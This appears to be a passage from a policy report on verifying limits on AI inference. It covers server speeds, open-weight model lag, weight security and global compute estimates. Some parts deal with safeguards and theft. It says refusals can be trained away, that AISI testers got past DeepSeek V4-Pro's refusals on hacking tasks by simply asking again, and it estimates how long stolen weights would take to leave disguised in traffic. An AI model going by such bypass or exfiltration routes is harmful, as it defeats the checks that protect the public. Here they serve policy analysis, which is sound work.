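Some tasks may need a single agent to work very fast, but that does not seem to require a large site. Zhao and colleagues calculate that when a model's experts are spread over many chips with ordinary data-centre links, generation cannot exceed 67 tokens a second for each user, while a rack like the GB200 could in theory reach about 1,200. Keeping the whole model in one server avoids those links. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis reported 340 tokens a second from one server of eight B200s, nearly twice the best result from a rack. The software, TileRT,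 serves only one request at a time, so this speed is expensive. With ordinary software, a tenfold increase in speed per user also cut the output of each chip to about a thirtieth.

The case for serving a model without a large cluster is weakest when the model is too big for one server. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of an eight-H100 server. SemiAnalysis writes that the H100's generation "struggles to serve K3 at all". Serving it on H100s would require linking at least three servers, which together draw about 39 kilowatts. Eight of Nvidia's newer 288 GB chips would hold the model comfortably.

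A bigger model thus raises the minimum size of a site, but the model would have to be enormous before this made sites easier to detect by satellite. A 10-megawatt site can power about 5,300 GB200 chips, with roughly a million gigabytes of memory in total. At 4 bits per parameter, a model would need about 2,000 trillion parameters to fill that memory, roughly 700 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

A verifier could also use the minimum size to check that a data centre was not running very large models. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the data centre could show this by dividing its chips into small groups, of four for example, with only slow links between the groups. They point out that Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on eight H100s at 16 bits. But at 4 bits its weights fit on three, so better compression would weaken such a rule.

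### Splitting one model among volunteers

All of these sites can hold a complete replica. Some researchers have instead tried splitting one model among machines that belong to different people and are connected over the internet. Each machine holds several consecutive layers, and every token has to pass through all the machines in turn.

The machines send one another the model's internal state, which is much larger than text. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, measured 416 KB for each step between machines when a model served 32 requests together. That is 13 KB for each token, about 6,000 times the token's size. They split a 30-billion-parameter model among three gaming chips in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, and found that the network took up 57 percent of the running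 time, compared with 18 percent when the machines were in one data centre.

These systems are usable but slow. According to *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026), Petals, an early example, ran a model of 176 billion parameters on volunteers' chips at about one step a second. Chen and colleagues built a successor, BloomBee, which was up to 1.76 times as fast. On simulated connections of 20 megabits a second, it generated 67 tokens a second with the 30-billion-parameter model, or about two for each of the 32 requests. They recommend it for work that doesn't need immediate results, such as processing large collections of documents.

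Tong and colleagues ran a model of 32 billion parameters on seven gaming chips and completed about 0.4 requests a second, up to 3.6 times as many as the comparison system. The chips were in several data centres with delays of only about 10 milliseconds between them, although the paper describes the machines as volunteer nodes. Home computers would probably do worse, because they have longer network delays and may be switched off at any moment.

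These experiments used models much smaller than the largest open-weight ones. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would need at least sixteen gaming chips with 32 GB each, and the data for every token would have to cross the internet fifteen times. A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on one such chip, so it does not need to be split. Splitting a model over the internet mainly helps people who cannot afford a suitable server. Anyone who can buy one gets much better results by keeping the whole model inside it and sending only text over the internet.

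## Which models can run on private machines

A private machine is useful for inference only if its owner has a copy of a model worth running, and the second premise of the dispersion argument is that such copies are available. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the premise depends on how good the models that fit on a phone, a gaming computer or a single server are, and how they compare with the models developers don't release.

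### Rounding the weights

Which models fit on a machine depends on quantisation, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers usually publish weights at 16 or 8 bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. To limit the error, it divides the weights into small groups and stores a scaling factor for each group. Epoch AI assumes that a typical 4-bit model takes 0.54 bytes per parameter, including these factors, which is about a quarter of its size at 16 bits.

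Rounding makes the model's answers somewhat worse. Most users find the loss acceptable at 4 bits, but Epoch warns that rounding to fewer bits tends to reduce quality significantly. Some developers avoid most of the loss by training a model to work at low precision. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights at about 4 bits. For other models, benchmark scores usually come from higher-precision versions, so a 4-bit copy at home will probably do slightly worse than the published score.

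The machine also needs memory for the cache and the software. Epoch's example is Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming chip with 32 GB of memory that cost less than $2,500 in August 2025. Epoch sets aside about 9 GB for the software and the cache of an 8,000-token conversation, which leaves room for a model with about 40 billion parameters. Models that reason at length before answering need a bigger cache. At 20,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 16 GB, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

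### A phone, a gaming computer and a server

The table gives one open-weight model for each size of machine. The speeds are upper limits for a single user, calculated from how fast the memory can deliver the weights needed for each token. Actual speeds are much lower.

| Machine | Model | Weights at 4 bits | Speed limit (tokens a second) | Score | A leading closed model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
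| Recent phone | Gemma 4 E4B (April 2026) | 2–5 GB | 30 | Similar to GPT-4o, which has 129 on Epoch's index | 159 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026) |
| Desktop with one RTX 5090 | Qwen 3.5, 35 billion parameters (February 2026) | 19 GB | 1,100 | 145 on Epoch's index | 159 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026) |
| Server with eight H100s | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 540 GB | 900 | 323 on Artificial Analysis's index | 368 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

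The evidence for phones is the weakest. The investor Tunguz reports that Google's free Gemma 4 E4B, which runs entirely on a phone, matches OpenAI's GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o came out. The comparison appears to rest on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and a small model can do well on those without matching GPT-4o on other tasks. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. It scores 30 points below GPT-5.5 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and that gap is nearly four times the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

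A gaming computer can run a much stronger model, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its maximum speed is high because it uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. A dense model of similar size could not exceed about 100 tokens a second on the same chip. In Epoch AI's table, the version that Alibaba hosts scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, although the margin of error is several points either way.

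A newer model can outperform an older one that needs more memory. According to the newsletter *The Hardware Stood Still*, single machines for local AI reached 128 GB in 2026, and some enthusiasts link several together to run larger models. gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, takes up about 65 GB and fits easily on one of these machines. It scores 141, four points below the newer Qwen, which is less than a third of its size. A computer that was harmless when its owner bought it can therefore become more capable when the owner downloads a newer model, and a verifier who recorded only the hardware would not notice.

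The server is much more expensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so eight would cost about $250,000. That is too much for most individuals, but a small company, a university department or a criminal group could afford it. Ergo appears to have about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. It fits on the server with about 100 GB left for caches.

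The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, may not fit on one such server. If it is as large as Kimi K3, it needs three of them, or one with newer chips.

### How far open-weight models trail

For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind, and several earlier flagships were two to six months behind.

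These figures give the lag on the day of release. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, was 93 days behind, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score in early September.

Other studies also find lags of several months, though the length depends on what they test:

- **General ability.** Epoch found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, which means that closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.
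- **Private tests.** *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those whose questions are secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret ones are probably the better guide.
- **Hacking.** AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar estimate from October 2026, six to seven months.

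In AISI's study, the lag varied even within one subject. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, but a long attack is closer to what a government would worry about.

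It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that, on one index, the gap peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. A single strong release can change the estimate by months, so negotiators should not rely on any one estimate.

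All of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true lag between the best existing models and the best downloadable ones is therefore longer than the published figures.

### When the frontier reaches a gaming chip

Epoch's latest estimate, from August 2025, is that the best open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming chip lag the best models of any kind by six to twelve months. Epoch included models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for its successor, the 5090, using whichever chip was the top one at the time. It fitted one trend line to these models' scores and another to those of the best models of any kind, then measured the average distance between the two. The lag was between 6.3 and 7.4 months on three of its four measures and 12.4 months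 on the fourth, which reflects users' preferences. Epoch adds that the lag in practical use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

The newer scores suggest the longer end of that range. The Qwen model came out in February 2026 with a score of 145, which OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier, in April 2025. The six-month figure would imply that a gaming chip can now run a model as capable as Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. That is hard to believe, because Ergo only reached that level in December and is about 25 times too big for the chip.

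If the trend continues, a government that wants to restrict the use of a newly released model's abilities has a few months before comparable weights can run on a private server, and perhaps a year before they can run on a gaming computer. Even a year is a short time for a treaty. MIRI's draft treaty identifies a similar danger in training, where better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. According to its notes, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them. The notes also call such monitoring morally undesirable.

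### Why nobody can recall a published model

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI notes that the company permanently loses all these options once the weights are public, because people can share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

Anyone with the weights can also change the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little more training can often undo this. Retraining is not always necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

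People who disagree about whether open-weight models are desirable agree that publishing weights cannot be undone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which calls it irresponsible to publish models that can help create weapons of mass destruction, warns that published weights stay accessible permanently. Microsoft (2026) defends open weights in an industry letter but accepts that developers cannot control them after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

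MIRI's draft deals with this by limiting changes to published models instead of their use. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had required more than 10^24 operations to train, and many of them had public weights. The draft would prohibit using more than 10^23 operations to train any of them further. MIRI considers that limit enforceable, but it also estimates that sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could remain unmonitored, would reach 10^22 operations in about a week. The same cluster would therefore reach 10^23 in about ten weeks, and removing a model's refusals takes far fewer operations than that.

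An inference limit that took effect today would therefore leave Kimi K3.1 Pro and everything weaker in private hands. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those models can do, especially whether they can carry out the AI research that Scher worries about.

### Keeping the strongest weights under guard

The first argument against the second premise is that the strongest models are closed. A few companies hold their weights, and customers never receive a copy.

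Scher and Thiergart's preferred remedy, guarding the weights in a few monitored data centres, relies on this. If no copy escapes, the verifier sees every use of the model, wherever the user is. The verifier then doesn't have to find every chip in the country, because undeclared chips could run only older or weaker models.

Theft is the most obvious threat to this plan, since a single stolen copy is enough. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats a leak like a deliberate release, because in either case the developer can no longer take the model out of service. The guards could limit how much data leaves the building, as ordinary answers are tiny compared with the weights, but a busy service produces many of them. DeepSeek's service generated about 360 GB of text a day in February 2025, at 17 bits per token. A thief who could disguise stolen data as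 a tenth of that traffic would need two weeks to remove a 500 GB model, though an employee with a portable drive might need only an afternoon.

Scher and Thiergart include protecting model weights among the measures that developers must start on early, and they expect well-resourced states to try to defeat any verification scheme. The state that hosts the data centre is especially hard to guard against, because it could order the developer to hand over a copy of a model and then run it in secret. Security against foreign spies would not prevent this, so foreign verifiers would need their own means of checking what leaves the building. Even then, they could not easily rule out a copy made before they arrived.

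The open-weight lag is a problem even if nobody steals anything. As long as developers keep publishing new models, the public ones catch up with a guarded model after some months, and the verifier is then watching only one of many places where people can get the same abilities. One developer publishing its weights is enough to cause this, even if all the others keep theirs secret. Guarding weights works much better if an agreement also stops the training of new models, because the public models would then stop catching up.

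Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, would still spread some of that advantage. Even if the weights stay secure, foreign developers can get the answers through ordinary customer accounts. Epoch lists distillation among the reasons small models have improved so quickly.

A limit on training would stop the largest distillation projects but not the small ones. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. MIRI's draft allows runs of up to 10^22 operations without approval, enough to train a dense model of 30 billion parameters on about 55 billion tokens. DeepSeek's service generated three times that many tokens in a day. A model of this size would probably not match its teacher in every subject, but it could learn a good deal about one and would run on a gaming chip.

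Guarding the weights could support a rule that only approved customers may use the newest models, provided the security is good enough and developers stop publishing weights. It does little to support a cap on a country's total inference, because that cap also covers old models.

### Plan A's ban on new open-weight models

In the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, the United States and China stop big companies from producing new open-weight models after 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post that defends the plan, says that nobody would search private computers for existing models.

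One argument for the ban is that little may be lost, because companies may not release the weights of much more expensive models anyway. The most recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and according to Astral Codex Ten, companies are unlikely to give away models that cost $10 billion. The other argument is that some models may be too dangerous without safeguards. The US government temporarily banned Claude Fable because it feared that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. Developers can't make an open-weight model safe in this way. Astral Codex Ten predicted that open models would become as capable as Fable within six to twelve months. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's measure of general ability when Kimi's weights came out in November.

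Supporters of open weights object that a ban would make everyone dependent on a few companies. Microsoft's letter argues that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, and that concentrating advanced AI in a few of them creates single points of failure. It adds that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, which cannot change their methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

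Many uses of open models have nothing to do with security. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Plan A would let these farmers keep the models they have but could deprive them of better ones.

Plan A would address the concentration of power by requiring open algorithms. Companies would keep their weights private but publish the research behind them, so that any company with as much computing power could build a comparable model. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Astral Codex Ten expresses less confidence, because a government could adopt the ban but drop the duty to publish research. A government can also order foreign companies to block its citizens, which would leave them with fewer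 models than the plan expects.

Open algorithms also make verification harder, because published research would help a secret project with enough chips train its own model. The plan therefore relies heavily on finding large clusters. The ban on publishing weights would be easy to check, since people would notice a release. But by the time inspectors noticed, copies would already be on machines around the world, and a country outside the agreement could publish a model without violating it.

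How capable these models are will also depend on when the ban begins. If open-weight models remain less than a year behind closed ones until then, the last ones published before the ban will be about as capable as the closed models of 2029 or 2030. People could keep running them on private machines for as long as the hardware lasted. A ban in 2027 would leave much weaker models in circulation, but governments would have to act sooner than Plan A expects. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

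## How much inference capacity exists and how it is estimated

The third premise of the dispersion argument is that much of the world's capacity lies outside the largest providers. Testing this requires an estimate of total capacity, but chip makers and AI developers seldom disclose the numbers needed to calculate it. Epoch AI has produced the most detailed public estimates, based on company accounts, power figures, press reports and satellite images.

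### Delivered, running and answering requests

Suppose a company takes delivery of 10,000 H100s in September and has 8,000 of them running by December, half for training and half for inference. Its installed capacity is 10,000, including the chips still in their boxes. Its operational capacity is 8,000, and its inference capacity is 4,000. But the company could switch the 4,000 training chips to inference overnight. A government will therefore count 8,000 if it worries about what a rival could do, and 4,000 if it wants to know what the rival is doing.

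Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running at that point if chips take three months to go from delivery to operation, and about 12 million if they take six.

Evidence on the delay is limited. The cloud company CoreWeave reported a delay of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, but overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months in early 2025. Manufacturers were then delivering about 4 million H100-equivalents a quarter, so each extra month of delay lowers the estimate by about 1.3 million.

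These figures are now a year old, and the stock has grown quickly since. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, adding about 13 million H100-equivalents. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as many, the total will pass 50 million by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but at least one manufacturer's sales are consistent with it. According to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU AI chips, shipped capacity in one quarter of 2026 equal to a tenth of everything sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

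### Dividing revenue by price

The estimate of 20 million comes mainly from company accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing hardware, which was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch uses Nvidia's comments to investors to divide this revenue among types of chip, then divides each part by an average price. The result therefore depends on the price assumed. For example, $10 billion of revenue from H100s would mean 400,000 chips at $25,000 each, but about 333,000 at $30,000. Published estimates of the H100's price range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include a share of the server's cost.

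Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting sales to China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8 percent above Huang's figure for Hopper and 15 percent below his figure for Blackwell.

The other manufacturers' sales are harder to estimate. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI works from Broadcom's revenue and its own estimate of what the chips cost to make. For the Chinese company Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the upper bound of most of its 90 percent intervals is about twice the lower bound. Its totals also include chips that have since worn out or been retired, though this matters little while most of the stock is new. *AI Chip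 Owners* adds that the figures leave out chips smuggled into China, which a verifier would particularly want to find.

Sales figures are useful for verification because the seller is often in a different country from the buyer, so a state that wants to hide its chips cannot simply falsify the seller's accounts. But the accounts do not show where the chips went, and the immediate customer may be a firm that assembles servers for somebody else.

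Customs records help show where this capacity is. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. An earlier survey of individual machines, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at 75 and 15 percent. The dates and methods differ, so the two need not match exactly. But for a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the difference between 10 and 15 percent is one million, a large uncertainty for a limit on China's total.

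### Turning 1.9 gigawatts into 1.7 million chips

A second method estimates inference capacity from electrical power. OpenAI has disclosed that the power capacity of the data centres it uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and had reached 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents.

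The conversion depends first on whether the 1.9 GW covers the computing equipment alone or the whole site, including the cooling. Epoch thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it covers the equipment alone. Epoch also makes small allowances for rounding and for errors in the figure, and its central estimate is 1.95 GW of computing equipment.

Next comes the power each chip needs. An H100's share of its server is 1,275 watts, and Epoch adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which makes about 1,453 watts. A GB200 chip needs about 2,090 watts by the same method, but it counts as 2.53 H100s. If OpenAI used only H100s, it would therefore have

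1,950,000,000 watts ÷ 1,453 watts = 1.34 million H100s.

If it used only GB200s, it would have 933,000 chips, worth 2.36 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's actual fleet mixes Hopper and Blackwell chips. OpenAI rents most of its chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that each year's additions resemble what Nvidia was selling shortly before. This gives about 148 Hoppers for every 100 Blackwells by the end of 2025. Those 248 chips draw 424 kilowatts and count as 401 H100-equivalents, or about 946 per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100-equivalents.

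This estimate is slightly too high, partly because it leaves out OpenAI's older A100 chips, which do less work per watt. Epoch's full model includes them and repeats the calculation many times with different assumptions. Its median is 1.74 million, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

If the 1.9 GW includes cooling, the estimate would drop to just over a million. A verifier could settle this by metering power at the site, but would still need to know which chips were inside, because 1,950 megawatts can power from 1.34 million to 2.36 million H100-equivalents, depending on the chips. This range will widen as manufacturers release more efficient chips and operators keep some older ones.

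### Cloud bills and token counts

OpenAI rents its chips, so its spending provides a check on the power estimate. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch estimates the rate of spending at the end of 2025 and divides it by the price of renting one H100-equivalent, which gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents. This is close to the 1.74 million estimated from power, although the two methods use different data. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimates are 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

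The evidence conflicts more for Anthropic. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, but its power capacity at the end of the year was supposedly 1.4 GW, or 74 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have expanded late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which are Amazon's and Google's own designs. The power figure may also be wrong, as it comes from a memo OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

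The main weakness of this method is its reliance on prices, which large customers negotiate in private. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If all of that went on rented chips, it would pay for about 3 million H100-equivalents at $1.50 an hour, or 1.8 million at $2.50.

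Estimating chips from token counts, which look like the most direct measure, requires assuming how large the models and requests are. By May 2026 Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 5 billion for the whole world. If requests had 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, the world was generating about 560 million output tokens a second. Epoch calculates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's capacity, could generate 20 billion a second for such requests with a model like Kimi K2.6.

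On those assumptions, all the world's reported AI traffic would have kept less than 3 percent of the Blackwell chips busy, or about 240,000 H100-equivalents. That is too low an estimate of inference capacity, because OpenAI alone probably devoted more than three times as many to inference. Its models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and providers also keep spare chips for busy hours. Many requests are also longer than assumed, and with 128,000 tokens of input the same chips could generate only a fortieth as much. A token count is therefore of little use to a verifier who does not also know which models were used and how long the requests were. It also omits unreported use by people who run models on their own chips.

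### Looking for the buildings

Epoch also looks for data centres directly, using satellite images and building permits. This works well for individual large sites, especially when the owner has also published some figures. SpaceX's two Colossus data centres near Memphis had at least 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000.

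It is hard to estimate total capacity from these sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity in March 2025, and Epoch AI's newer survey of data centres still covers a minority. Extrapolating from the known sites can produce large errors. Epoch once used Project Rainier to estimate that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch's *Changelog* records that the estimate fell to about 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed figures of its own. A Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, so the correction removed roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents from the estimated world total.

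Satellite images also can't show whether the chips inside a finished building are switched on. Colossus 2 was due to receive a second batch of 110,000 chips around the turn of the year. Epoch infers from the images that these chips were probably not yet running in January 2026, but it puts the chance that some were running by 31 December at one in three. The batch amounts to 278,000 H100-equivalents, half as much as the rest of Colossus.

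### What five developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines these methods to estimate how much capacity five leading developers used in December 2025. The figures cover research, training and inference, and include rented chips.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
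| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch has to guess how much of each parent company's capacity goes to its AI laboratory. For DeepMind, it multiplies Google's estimated stock of 5 million by the share that was probably running (69 percent) and then by DeepMind's probable share of that (46 percent, though anything from a third to two-thirds is plausible).

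The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 percent of the operational stock if that stock was 16 million and 51 percent if it was 12 million. Whether these companies used more than half of the world's AI capacity therefore depends on the assumed delay. Epoch's best guess is that they used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as image generators and social media recommendation systems.

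This only partly supports the third premise. Much capacity is outside the five developers, but much of that is in data centres belonging to the hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI chips. A verifier would find those data centres fairly easily, whoever was renting the machines.

### How much of it is inference?

The figures so far measure only what the chips could do, which is a basic shortcoming when applying them to an inference limit. The same chips can train a model or run one, and sales records and satellite images do not show which they are doing.

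Epoch concludes from reported figures that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing capacity for research and development in 2025 and the other half for serving customers. Research took a larger share in 2024. The evidence is mostly about spending. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, which was half of its cloud bill.

However, research computing includes more than training. Epoch believes that most of OpenAI's in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Much of a laboratory's own work also consists of running models, especially in reinforcement learning. If half of OpenAI's research computing was inference, 75 percent of its capacity was running inference. If a tenth was, the share was 55 percent. An agreement that capped inference would have to specify whether this internal use counts, and a developer that wanted to exclude it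 could describe a good deal of it as training.

Estimates of inference capacity also depend on whether they count recommendation and advertising models. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that about half of Meta's AI chips were training and running the models that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Running these models is inference in the ordinary sense, but it is hardly what governments fear. Epoch excludes this work from its estimates for Google's and Meta's laboratories. A treaty could do the same, but inspectors would then need to distinguish models that rank photographs from models that write computer code.

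Some inference is also easy to count twice or not at all, because cloud companies sell access to other developers' models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and may use up to a quarter as much capacity for this as OpenAI uses itself. Epoch probably leaves this capacity out of OpenAI's total, but its total for Anthropic includes the capacity that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models for their customers, because Anthropic pays for it. A verifier who collected declarations from all these companies would have to make sure that exactly one of them declared each chip.

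Nobody has a good estimate of global inference capacity. If inference used 40 to 80 percent of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, it used roughly 5 to 13 million. The range is wide because neither the total capacity in operation nor the share used for inference is well known.

### Gaming cards, laptops and phones

Epoch's counts cover specialised AI chips for data centres but leave out gaming cards and the processors in laptops, phones and cars, so a total for consumer devices has to start from assumptions. One could assume that there are 200 million gaming computers whose chips average 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 500 million laptops and 4 billion phones whose chips average 10 trillion. For comparison, Epoch rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion such operations a second.

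| Device | Assumed number | Operations a second, each | H100-equivalents on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming computers | 200 million | 100 trillion | 10 million |
| Laptops | 500 million | 10 trillion | 2.5 million |
| Phones | 4 billion | 10 trillion | 20 million |

The total of about 33 million could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. It still suggests that the world's consumer devices can do about as much arithmetic as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but the comparison is very misleading for running large models.

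Four billion phones could not run a single copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, however much arithmetic capacity they have in total, mainly because of memory. No phone or single gaming card can hold a model with a trillion parameters, and splitting one among many machines over the internet is slow. Adding up the phones' arithmetic capacity is therefore not a valid way to estimate how many copies they could run.

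Phones can run small models, but their memory limits them to a small fraction of the speed their processors could reach. A phone that performs 10 trillion operations a second could calculate 1,250 tokens a second with a model of 4 billion parameters. Its memory can deliver the weights only fast enough for about 30, so the phone uses about 2 percent of its arithmetic capacity. A data centre gets around this by serving many users each time it reads the weights. Epoch calculates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 becomes more productive with each additional user, up to about 870 simultaneous users. A phone usually has one user and little spare memory for other people's conversations.

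Consumer devices are also idle or busy with something else for most of the day. Using them for AI would require the owners' consent or undetected malware. A phone battery holds roughly 15 watt-hours, so a phone drawing 5 watts for AI would run out in three hours, and its owner would probably notice the heat well before then. Gaming computers are better suited because they have mains power and proper cooling, but only a small minority have enough memory for a model like the 35-billion-parameter Qwen.

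Negotiators could reasonably leave phones out of a cap on total capacity. If they counted every device by its rated operations, more than half of the world's total might come from machines that can't run the models they are worried about. Some of the other omissions in Epoch's figures matter more. For instance, Epoch rounds sales of Nvidia's L40 down to zero, although one analyst expected them to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. The L40 is a cheaper data-centre chip and, unlike phones, sits in servers that run all day.

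### How accurate would a cap need to be?

How accurately a verifier must estimate capacity depends on how large a violation the other parties could tolerate. The state in the earlier example has promised to stay below 400,000 H100s and is running 500,000. If a verifier could estimate its capacity as precisely as Epoch estimates OpenAI's, the 90 percent interval would run from about 360,000 to 630,000. That range includes the cap, so the verifier could suspect a violation but not demonstrate one. To be 95 percent confident of a violation, the verifier would need a central estimate about 40 percent above the cap.

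That calculation covers all running chips. If the cap applied only to inference, the verifier would also need to know what share of those chips was used for inference, and a state accused of exceeding the cap could always claim that the extra chips were training models or ranking advertisements. Negotiators could avoid this dispute by capping operational capacity and counting every running chip as if it did only inference. Such a cap would be much easier to check, but it would also restrict training, medical research and social media, so governments would have to want a limit on AI computing in general.

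A cap in H100-equivalents is also weak because the unit measures arithmetic, while inference often depends more on memory. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6 times. Agent capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose by about 77 percent. A country could replace its old chips with new ones, stay at 400,000 H100-equivalents and run far more agents. The parties would have to revise the unit regularly or base the cap on measured performance, as Epoch has begun to do with its own index.

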